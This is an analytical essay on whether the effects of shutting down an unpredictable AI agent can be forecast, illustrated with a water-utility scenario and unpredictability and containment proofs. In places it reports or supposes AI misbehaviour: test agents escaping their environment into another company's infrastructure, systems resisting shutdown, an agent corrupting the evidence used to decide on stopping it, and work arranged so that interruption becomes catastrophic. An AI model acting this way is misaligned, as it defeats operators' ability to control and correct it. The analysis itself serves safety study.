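# Can We Know the Consequences of Shutting Down a Highly Capable, Unpredictable AI System?

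## What it means to stop an AI system, and what can follow

Shutting down an AI system means deliberately interrupting it, whether by pausing one process on one machine or by withdrawing a model from everyone who uses it. Engineers and legislators treat the ability to do this as a basic safeguard, like the emergency stop on a machine tool. Many researchers have studied whether a highly capable system would let people stop it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that AI governance frameworks mostly neglect what happens after the stop, because they treat withdrawal as a technical step that is over once the system is off.

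The consequence of stopping an AI system is the difference between what happens if it stops and what would have happened if it had continued. Only one of these futures takes place, and before the decision both are forecasts. Forecasting is harder when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, accounts and networks, with little human involvement. It is harder still when the agent is unpredictable, meaning its operators cannot reliably foresee its specific actions even if they know its goal.

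Suppose a water utility uses an agent to schedule the pumps that fill its storage tanks and to buy the electricity that runs them. The power bill falls for a year. Then the operators notice that the agent is filling some tanks at odd hours, buying electricity for nights when demand should be low, and exchanging messages with a supplier's software. When they ask it for reasons, its answers do not match the logs. No customer has lost water. The agent may have found a better schedule, or it may have developed a fault. The shift manager can stop it tonight, and she has to judge what will happen if she does and if she does not.

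### The kinds of stop

She has several ways of doing it, because an agent has parts. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, separates the model, which only produces output, from the program that turns the output into actions through the accounts and tools it can reach. Both run on servers, often belonging to different firms, and beneath the servers are processors and a power supply. Perez counts six sites at which someone could halt a running agent and finds that a halt at any one of them leaves something going elsewhere. For the water utility the main choices are these:

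| Kind of stop | What it halts | What can carry on | Can the utility undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the process | The agent's program, with its working state kept | Pump schedules and electricity bids already sent | Yes, from the saved state |
| Revoking permissions | Access to the pumps and the trading account | Commands already accepted; attempts through other tools | Yes, by issuing new credentials |
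| Cutting the network | All contact with the outside | Work on the local machine; tasks handed to others | Yes, though messages sent meanwhile may be lost |
| Withdrawing the model | New output, for every customer of the supplier | The utility's own program, with requests already issued | Only the supplier can, and only while it keeps the weights |
| Cutting power | Everything on those machines | Copies elsewhere; all outside effects | The power returns; unsaved memory and damaged logs do not |
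| Deleting the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Any future run from that copy | Other copies; all outside effects | Only if a copy survives |

The stops that are easiest to reverse also tend to leave the most in place. For permissions, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. If the utility only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and the trust of other systems, and a compromised agent that keeps these remains a threat.

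Even withdrawing a model from all its users can be temporary. On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. By Perez's account, it restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. It could not have done so if it had deleted the models' weights.

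Restarting a stopped system, however, does not reverse the effects of the stop. If the manager pauses the agent at midnight and resumes it at six, the hours of cheap electricity have passed and the tanks are at whatever level they reached during the pause.

The operator needs any of these stops to end in a safe state, a condition in which the halted system and whatever it controlled cause no further harm. For a machine tool, that is usually "off". But a water network with every pump off loses pressure, and dirty groundwater can then seep into the pipes through leaks. The utility's safe state is something more like pumps under simple local controls, tanks between set levels, no open bids for electricity and no tasks waiting to run. Someone has to draw up that list, preferably before it is needed. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can halt high-risk systems "in a safe state"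 but, as Perez points out, does not define the term. For an agent, the safe state depends on which part the operator stopped and what that stop preserved.

### What "just switch it off" assumes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published that October, accept that people can switch off an AI system in many settings. A model on known infrastructure can lose its connection, permissions or hardware within minutes. But they identify three assumptions behind the common reassurance that computers can be switched off: that people find the danger in time, that the danger sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it creates no greater hazard.

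The utility's operators noticed the odd pumping by chance, some weeks after it began, so the assumption about timing is doubtful. The assumption about reach is doubtful too, because the agent has been exchanging messages with software that belongs to somebody else. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in, and the manager controls only the component.

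Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In roughly four-fifths of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no one had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means for agents and physical machines, and mostly the legal authority for informational and economic harms. The sample is skewed because harms prevented by an early stop are rarely reported, and the results depend on how language models read the entries. Still, they count against the assumption that someone can always stop a harmful system.

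A stop can be useful even when no one has located the system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. This protected its own systems, which is less than stopping the agents themselves.

That leaves the assumption that the stop itself creates no greater hazard, on which the manager's decision largely turns.

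### Five routes from a stop to its consequences

The most familiar route is dependence, the extent to which people, firms or other systems fail or slow down when the AI system is gone. A 2016 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities used the example of air traffic control, where it is unclear who could land the planes with pencil and paper once the computer is unplugged. The post gave the usual answer, which is to keep simpler back-up systems and manual controls, but these may not exist. Suppose three people scheduled the utility's pumps by hand before the agent came, two have since left, and the third has not drawn up a full schedule in a year. Frimpong expects that removing a system will not restore the skills it displaced, though he bases this on older research into automation rather than on measurements of AI withdrawals. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, cited in *Law at the Speed of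 AI* (2026), observes that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause significant economic loss. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can have the legal authority and the physical key to stop a system and still be unable to use either because it has no alternative.

A stop can also leave an action unfinished. Suppose the agent opens a valve at one o'clock to move water between two tanks, planning to close it at three. If the manager stops the agent at two, the valve stays open and the lower tank overflows. Software engineers have a partial remedy called rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for supervising agents at work in businesses, combines rollback with compensating actions for steps that have already taken effect, "if available". That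 qualification matters because some steps cannot be reversed. The program can restore a database entry, but it can only resell electricity that the agent has already bought, at whatever price the market then offers, and it cannot recover the spilled water.

A persistent effect is something the system started that continues after the stop, such as a sent instruction or released code. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how work that an agent has delegated or scheduled can continue without it, and how saved instructions and altered settings can keep affecting other programs. A shutdown may not reverse an effect that has reached another organisation's systems. If the agent has told a supplier to deliver a third less chlorine for the coming month, the order stands whether or not the agent is running, so the stop did not cause it. But if the agent would have corrected the order the following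 week, when stocks ran low, the stop prevents that correction, and the shortage is a consequence of the stop.

Frimpong's main case shows how long a system's effects can last after it is withdrawn. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefit. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, well after the system was withdrawn, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The withdrawal failed to repair these harms but did not cause them. His other case, a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after finding it biased against women, is weaker. He concedes that no public evidence shows whether the tool kept influencing the company's hiring, and that any claim that it did is inference.

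Stopping a system may also provoke reactions from the system itself, from other agents or from people. A capable system might resist the stop, a possibility that laboratories have studied at length. It might also comply badly. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The 2016 post described a system that arranges its work so that any interruption would be catastrophic, and called the idea a bit fanciful. An agent could create much the same danger without intending to. If the utility's agent saves money by keeping the tanks lower than a human scheduler would, it uses up the reserve that would have made a stop harmless.

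Lu notes that a stop may trigger further activity, and that where a service has to continue, a trusted replacement may need to take over before the agent stops. Other agents can react to the stopped agent's silence. If the supplier's software receives no messages from the utility, it might sell the power reserved for the utility to someone else. The night staff might distrust every setting the agent has touched and run all the pumps at full speed through the most expensive hours of the day. Customers who hear that the water company has switched off its AI might all fill their bathtubs on the same evening.

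Finally, a stop can destroy valuable things, of which evidence is the easiest to overlook. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify their own memory and skills, recommends isolating the suspect material and recording where it came from before deleting anything, so that the repair does not erase the history of the fault. If the manager cuts the power and the system's working memory is lost, the utility may never learn whether the odd pumping was a malfunction. It will then have little evidence to help it decide whether to install the next version.

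Stopping the system also ends its future benefits. The operators know about some of these, like the lower power bill, but may not know about others. Perhaps the agent was filling tanks at odd hours to spare a pump that was about to fail. Stopping a faulty agent also prevents the harm it would have gone on to do. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises firms to work out ahead of time what they can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. The cost of doing nothing is easy to leave out when a shutdown looks expensive.

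### The sceptical argument

Several of these routes run through facts about the agent that the manager does not have. She does not know what it has arranged with the supplier, or what it would have done about the chlorine. This suggests a general argument that her question has no answer:

1. Nobody can foresee the actions of a highly capable, unpredictable system.
2. The consequences of stopping such a system depend on what it has done and on what it would have done.
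3. So nobody can foresee the consequences of stopping it.

The argument has some force, but it is open to several objections. One is that the claim about unforeseeable actions may cover less than it seems to. Formal proofs show that certain kinds of prediction are impossible, but we can fail to foresee an agent's next action and still know a good deal about its actions as a group. For example, an agent with no access to the chlorine dosing equipment cannot change the dose directly, however clever it is, though it may still persuade someone with access to change it.

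Another is the phrase "what it has done". Those actions are in the past, so finding them requires inspection rather than prediction. Lu's proposal for orderly shutdown relies on records of the work each agent starts or delegates. The sceptic can answer that records are often incomplete, and Perez adds that a capable system may be able to corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

The consequences also depend on facts about the utility, such as how many hours of water the tanks hold, whether the local pump controls work and who is on shift tomorrow. The manager can check these without predicting what the agent will do. This helps more when such facts determine more of the total effect, and that share will differ from one system to the next.

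The step to the conclusion needs separate support because it relies on the unstated principle that whatever depends on something unforeseeable is itself unforeseeable. That principle is false as a general rule. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn this year but can still estimate the total claims quite well, because it insures many similar houses and has a long record of fires. Someone about to stop a new kind of agent for the first time may have neither a large number of similar cases nor a long record to estimate from.

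The manager does not need to foresee everything that would happen tomorrow under each choice. A range of outcomes might be enough, or grounds for thinking one option worse than the other. If the agent's unpredictability prevents her from foreseeing the consequences of stopping it, it also prevents her from foreseeing the consequences of letting it run, so the argument gives her no reason to leave it on.

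## What theory shows about predicting a more capable system

The sceptical argument begins with the claim that nobody can foresee the actions of a highly capable, unpredictable system. If "unpredictable" is taken strictly, this is true by definition. The questions that need testing are whether high capability makes a system unpredictable and, if it does, how much people can still foresee. Some theorists argue from what it means for one mind to be smarter than another, and others from mathematical limits on what any computer program can determine about other programs.

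### A proof that nobody can predict a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the shortest argument from intelligence. He sets out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
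2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the system.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as the system. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision correctly. Someone who predicted nineteen in twenty would still differ from the system on some decisions, so the contradiction would not arise. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, writing that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that unpredictability only restricts how well it can do, most severely with very capable systems in novel domains. He also suggests measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the system did, which makes unpredictability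 a matter of degree. The degree matters to a manager, who is much better off if her agent surprises her once a month than once an hour.

The third step is the doubtful one. A theatre nurse who has worked with the same surgeon for ten years can often predict which instrument he will ask for next, though she could not perform the operation. She relies on his habits rather than the understanding of the patient that guides his decisions. Her predictions will fail when the patient's anatomy is unusual, which fits Yampolskiy's remark about novel domains. But most of a pump scheduler's nights are routine, and on those nights people with a good record of its past behaviour may predict it quite well without matching its intelligence.

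People can also use machines to help them predict. If the water utility gave an exact copy of its agent the same inputs, the copy's output would predict the agent's, apart from any randomness built into the program, without anyone at the utility becoming smarter. *Vinge's Principle*, an article from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, allows for this by limiting its version of the claim to prediction "without machine aid". In practice, some of the inputs would not exist yet, such as tomorrow's electricity prices and the supplier's replies, so the utility would get conditional forecasts, such as "if the price falls below this, the agent will buy".

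The proof also treats intelligence as the quality of decisions. A system might instead outdo people mainly in speed. A person could then work out each of its decisions if given a week, but that would be too late for a manager who has to decide tonight.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that an AI can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them with its strategies, because it may search a part of a problem that they handle badly. The utility therefore does not need to settle whether its agent is smarter than its staff, since a mediocre agent could also have produced the odd pumping hours.

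### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

A writer cannot work out in detail what a much smarter character would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

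More generally, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. This is known as Vinge's principle. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not always predict its moves, but they still expected it to win, and they could be more confident of this the stronger they made it.

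The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for an observer's state of being less sure of a system's actions but surer of their outcome. In its thought experiment, a spectator has to give odds on each of Deep Blue's chess moves. In a position with 20 legal moves, she can give each a 5 per cent chance, and over many games those odds will be accurate but not very informative. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her odds. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

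When Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, she should suspect that its search found something good that she had missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder chosen at random.

This is another counterexample to the sceptic's assumption that anything that depends on unforeseeable actions is itself unforeseeable. The insurer needed many similar houses to make a forecast, but the chess spectator can forecast the result of a single game because she knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win.

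The utility's manager, by contrast, does not know which kind of player she has. If the agent is working properly, its strange schedule is probably better than the one she would have drawn up, but if it has developed a fault, the schedule is probably worse. The pumping hours alone will not settle which is true, but evidence about the agent might, such as its results over the past year or a change to its software shortly before the odd hours began.

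### What is left when the goal is unknown

The spectator's confidence depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, attributes the programmers' own confidence to their knowledge of its design. They understood how it searched possible continuations and concluded from this that it would steer towards winning positions. The developers of a present-day agent have weaker grounds for such confidence, because they train it on data and then have to infer its goals largely from its behaviour. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

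Knowing a system's goal lets us predict only the outcomes that the goal specifies. In chess this matters little, because nobody minds how many pawns the winner loses. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy observes, many paths lead to any desired state, and most of them have harmful side effects. If the agent's goal is to meet demand for water at the lowest power cost, the manager can predict that the taps will run and the bill will be low. But she cannot tell from the goal how full the tanks will be at four in the morning, or what the agent will have agreed with the supplier by then. How badly stopping the agent would go depends heavily on side effects like these.

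*Vingean uncertainty* gives some reason to think that people can predict something about an agent without knowing its goal. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. This example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. Yampolskiy expects it to hold for all sufficiently intelligent agents. At the utility, it suggests that the agent will tend to keep its power supply, its credentials and its access to the pumps, whatever its final goal. But it doesn't help predict how much chlorine the agent will order. It also assumes that the agent pursues some goal effectively, which a malfunctioning agent may not do.

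In 1993, Vinge made a stronger claim than the principle named after him. He described "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which superhuman intelligence makes things unknowable. In 1998, Hanson collected comments on this from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, neither of whom accepted Vinge's claim.

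Bostrom thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also argued that people will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, which will then determine what the world looks like. A forecaster could therefore list the few sets of values its creators are likely to hold and work out where each would lead. This method again depends on knowing the system's goal, so it works only if the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend. A manager puzzled by her agent's behaviour has reason to doubt that they did. Bostrom was also forecasting the distant future, when a system has had time to reach its goal, whereas a shutdown would interrupt it partway.

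Nielsen's reply is more useful to her. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. At the very least, he argued, they could use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. This doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, because the agent cannot make a pump move more water than its capacity allows or a tank drain faster than its outlet permits.

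In his reply to the comments, Vinge restated his view, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied, in a post to the later discussion titled *Singularity*, that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The weaker wording still allows a good deal of prediction by ruling outcomes out.

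### How much people can exclude

Exclusion fails where people cannot survey an agent's options. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a given domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A novice at chess cannot imagine everything a strong program might do, but he knows it will not knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, he can foresee everything that matters because people can also play it perfectly.

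Yudkowsky warns that this safety lasts only while the program acts within the game. Every computer is part of the real world, and he imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but agents do sometimes act outside the task they were given, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

These articles call a domain "rich" if it meets two conditions, which *Rich domain* sets out. First, it has too many possible strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to search them all for the best ones. Second, its known workings give people no easy way to place absolute bounds on what can happen. A water network meets the first condition because it has an enormous number of possible pump schedules, but it largely fails the second because engineers know how pumps and pipes behave.

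There is less reason for confidence about the supplier's staff and software. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as an example of a domain where past surprises should make people expect more. Its main illustration is a person from the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth would cool a house. He might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but he would not think of an air conditioner. Even if he saw the blueprint, he would not expect it to work, because he does not know how pressure relates to temperature. Similarly, an agent that knew something about its surroundings that its operators did not could use a strategy they would not recognise as one. The article also says that people know some domains very well. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The article leaves open whether,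 even under the best conditions, anyone could be 80 per cent confident of having contained an AI on a sealed computer, or only 20 per cent.

So the manager can say a lot about the range of tank levels her agent could produce by morning, but much less about what its messages could persuade other people to do.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The mathematical limits apply to all programs, intelligent or not. They go back to the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently studied what is now called the halting problem: determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. The answer is obvious for many programs, but Turing and Church showed that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and input.

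Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. It is undecidable, for example, whether two programs always give the same results, or whether a password checker accepts only one password. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which anyone can check.

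Whether a program is harmful can depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. Mathematicians have long suspected, but never proved, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests the even numbers one after another and opens every drain valve in the water network if it finds an exception. Although its code would be very short, nobody knows whether this program is dangerous, because finding out would require proving or disproving the conjecture.

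Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this kind of example into a general proof. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people. The proof shows that nobody can write it:

1. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so by itself it cannot hurt anyone.
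2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, once that has finished, runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T halts. So it harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

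Alfonseca and colleagues define a containment system as one that would use Harm to block a program's harmful actions and allow the rest. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume it can simulate any other program, receives input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, no containment system can be right in every case.

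### One program, run for one night

The theorem concerns a method that has to work for every program and every input. For one program with one input, the right answer is either yes or no, so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. A single case is therefore never undecidable in the mathematical sense. People may still not know which answer is correct and have to look for evidence about that case, but the theorem is no reason to expect that they will fail.

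A time limit can also make the question answerable. No one knows whether the number-testing program will ever open the valves, but anyone can find out whether it will open them within its first million steps by running a copy for that many steps with the valves disconnected. The manager's question has a time limit too, because she wants to know about tonight and perhaps the next few weeks. A faithful copy might take as long to run as the agent itself, and its input includes the weather, the power market and other people's software. These difficulties are serious, but they come from limited computing time and missing information, and she can reduce them.

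Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point with a puzzle called the busy beaver. The goal is to find the program of a given size that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape when it stops. No general method solves the puzzle for every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had solved it for the smallest sizes, and about forty programs remained unresolved at the next size up. Undecidability here means that the work needed grows without limit as the programs get bigger. For a large agent, that work may be impossible in practice, which is a reason to ask narrower questions about the agent.

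The paper's claims also became narrower. In a preprint under the same title, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that containment is impossible in principle. By 2021 they claimed this only of total containment, and added that approximate methods might make the rate of wrong verdicts arbitrarily small, though never zero. That is a best case, and an average error rate can mislead because it depends on which programs one averages over, and a capable agent trying to escape detection would look for the cases the checker gets wrong.

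The proof does not depend on the system's intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and the same reasoning applies to phone apps, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, but people reasonably use their phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence will extend to a superintelligence that keeps adapting. If it does not, the reason will be the lack of a long record with such systems, since the theorem applies equally to both.

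Engineers can sometimes get a proof by checking only part of a system. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted kinds of program and is used in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think it is no use for a superintelligence that takes the whole world as its input. But a utility could still prove something about its tanks, though not about the agent, by placing a small program between the agent and the pumps. The program would refuse any command that would take a tank below a set level, and the utility would verify only that program.

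### Predicting at a coarser scale

Some systems are hard to predict even when people know all their rules and the exact starting state. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states, so finding its state after a million steps requires working through all million. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such a process might still be predictable in less detail.

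They tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a new rule that correctly described the blocks. Their test amounts to the equation

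$$B(F^{nk}(x)) = G^{k}(B(x))$$

where x is any starting row, F one step of the original rule, G one step of the new rule, B the operation that turns cells into blocks, k the number of coarse steps, and n the number of original steps in each coarse one. In words, running the detailed system and then blurring the result has to give the same answer as blurring the starting row and running the new rule.

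They found a new rule for 240 of the 256. One of these, rule 146, produces a seemingly random pattern. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule that makes solid stretches of 1s shrink until they disappear. They found no new rule for the other 16, and could not say whether this was for some deep reason or because they had run out of computing power.

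The finding is weaker than the total suggests. A new rule for the blocks can be as complicated as the old one, so finding it does not always make the system predictable. Only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, was known for certain to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable coarse version of it, but this version predicts only that the sequence 01010 will not appear after the start, a result they call trivial. They showed that a system with no shortcut for predicting its details can still have one for answering some coarser question, though perhaps not the question people want answered.

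*Prediction* (2010) compares this with the air in an office, where temperature and pressure are easy to predict even though nobody can follow any of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules after a few collisions. Yampolskiy uses much the same comparison for intelligent systems. The comparison needs care because the molecules' random movements largely cancel out, whereas an agent's actions may all push in one direction. A capable agent, unlike air, might also change its behaviour if it learned which totals its operators were watching.

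Some constraints hold whatever the agent does. The water in the tanks at six o'clock equals the water there at midnight, plus what the pumps brought in, minus what customers used and what leaked. Every schedule the agent could choose must satisfy this equation. If the manager knows the pumps' capacity and has a fair idea of the night's demand, she can put upper and lower limits on the stored water without predicting any of the agent's commands.

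### What the theorems leave out

The theory shows that people can't reliably list everything a running agent will do, at least where the agent is smarter than they are, and that no test can correctly sort every possible agent into harmful and harmless. An operator therefore has to decide without either. She can still estimate odds, identify physical limits and forecast some totals, though how good these are varies from system to system.

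None of these results directly concerns a system that has stopped. Yampolskiy's proof is about a system's decisions, and a stopped agent makes none. Harm(R, D) concerns what follows if R runs. The containment system of Alfonseca and colleagues can either let a program run or disable it, and disabling always counts as the safe choice. That may be fair for a program in a sealed test, but disabling an agent that has just opened a valve between two tanks may cause a flood. A check suited to the manager's decision would have to estimate the harm both with the agent running and with it stopped. The theorems don't establish whether the outcome is any easier to predict once the agent has stopped.

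## Defining and comparing the outcomes of stopping and continuing

The sceptic's second premise was that the consequences of stopping a system depend on what it has done and on what it would have done. That is true, but past and future actions matter in different ways. The consequence of a stop is a subtraction:

$$D = V(\text{stop}) - V(\text{continue})$$

V(stop) is the value of everything that happens over some period if the manager stops the agent in a particular way at a particular time. V(continue) is the value of everything that happens over the same period if she leaves it running. D is V(stop) minus V(continue), so stopping is better if D is positive. The agent's past actions affect both values, because both futures begin with tonight's tank levels, contracts and settings. If the stop works, the agent's future actions affect only V(continue).

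Comparing the outcomes requires deciding which effects to count and over what period. The utility might count money, hours without water and cases of illness, and stopping may look worse than continuing the next morning but better by the end of the month. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, asks operators to document in advance what a shutdown would mean for people, work processes and costs, and to compare that with the damage that could arise without one. It also asks for separate plans for short, medium-term and permanent shutdowns, and for shutting down only some functions.

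### Why nobody observes D

Holland (1986) pointed out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of one action is always relative to another. So stopping the agent may look wise compared with leaving it unsupervised, but wasteful compared with having a person approve each of its commands.

He also named the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. If a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course, nobody can observe the final test score she would have got on the standard one. Similarly, if the manager stops the agent tonight, she will find out how the stop went, but V(continue) will remain an estimate.

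People often feel they know both outcomes anyway. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland notes that this person would be less sure if the light had already been going on and off for no apparent reason. An unpredictable agent is more like that second light, so we can be less sure what would have happened otherwise.

One way around the problem is to assume that a case behaves the same way at different times. The utility could run the agent on Monday, pause it on Tuesday and compare the two nights. This works only if the nights are alike and Monday's run does not affect Tuesday's result, but the water left in the tanks on Monday carries over to Tuesday. Another way is to stop the agents at twenty utilities chosen at random, leave twenty others running and compare the average outcomes. That estimates the average effect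 across utilities, but the effect at this utility may differ. Nobody can fully test the assumptions behind either method.

D can still be easier to estimate than either of its terms, because some of the uncertainty is common to both:

$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(V_{\text{stop}}) + \text{Var}(V_{\text{continue}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(V_{\text{stop}}, V_{\text{continue}})$$

Var measures how uncertain a quantity is, and Cov measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose the manager does not know whether tomorrow will be hot, and a hot day would cost the utility an extra £3,000 whether or not the agent is running. The weather then makes both outcomes uncertain but does not affect the difference between them. It would affect the difference if heat were much worse without the agent, for instance because only the agent could refill the tanks fast enough.

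### Is the stopped future easier to predict?

One could reply to the sceptic that an effective stop prevents new surprises from the agent. After that, the outcome depends on pumps, pipes, staff and weather, which the utility understood before it had an agent. V(stop) should therefore be fairly easy to estimate, even if V(continue) is not.

I think this reply is right in many ordinary cases, but it holds only if the stop is complete, few effects persist and little depends on the agent.

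A stop is incomplete if, for example, the agent has handed part of the scheduling to a second program that keeps sending commands. Lu notes that incomplete records of such work also make it harder to stop only the affected tasks. A manager who can't tell which jobs belong to the agent might halt everything on the server, unintentionally shutting down an unrelated program that warns of low pressure.

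Persistent effects can make familiar systems behave unexpectedly. The manager expects the local controls to start each pump when its tank falls to a set level. If the agent changed those levels in March, the controls will still use the new ones after the agent has stopped. She can discover this by reading the settings, but only if she thinks to check them.

People depend on some systems much more than others. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, mentions that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay because of its toxic output and that Meta withdrew Galactica because it made things up. Both were new, and few people relied on them. *Deployment Corrections* also warns that in certain industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. At the utility, nobody can tell whether the one remaining scheduler, who is out of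 practice, would produce a decent plan.

A deeper objection is that an agent may make the future more predictable in the respects it controls. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest that without a powerful AI, probability is likely to be spread widely over many possible futures, whereas a powerful unconstrained AI would probably produce a highly optimised future. They offer this as an untested intuition, but it matches the spectator's confidence that Deep Blue would win. Suppose the agent has reliably brought the tanks to within 2 per cent of its target by six each morning, using a different sequence of commands each night. The manager could then predict the morning level better with the agent running than with the rusty scheduler, though she could predict far fewer of the commands. This applies only while the agent is working properly, and she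 doubts that it is.

Even if all three conditions hold, the reply covers only one of the two outcomes that D compares. Suppose she knows for certain that stopping will cost £6,000 in overtime and more expensive electricity. If the agent is working properly, continuing will cost £2,000, and D is minus £4,000. If it has a fault that will burn out a pump, continuing will cost £50,000, and D is plus £44,000. Unless she knows whether the agent has the fault, she can't tell whether stopping is better, even though she knows exactly what it will cost.

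### What counts as doing nothing

Research on side effects has had to define something very close to V(stop). Researchers in this area try to train agents to do their tasks without needless damage, such as a robot that carries a box across a room without breaking a vase. The usual method reduces the agent's reward for each change it makes, so it requires a baseline course of events to measure the change against.

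Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several baselines. Their penalty, relative reachability, is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the actual state of the world, s′<sub>t</sub> is the baseline state, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all possible states. Breaking a vase makes every state in which it is intact unreachable, and the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases.

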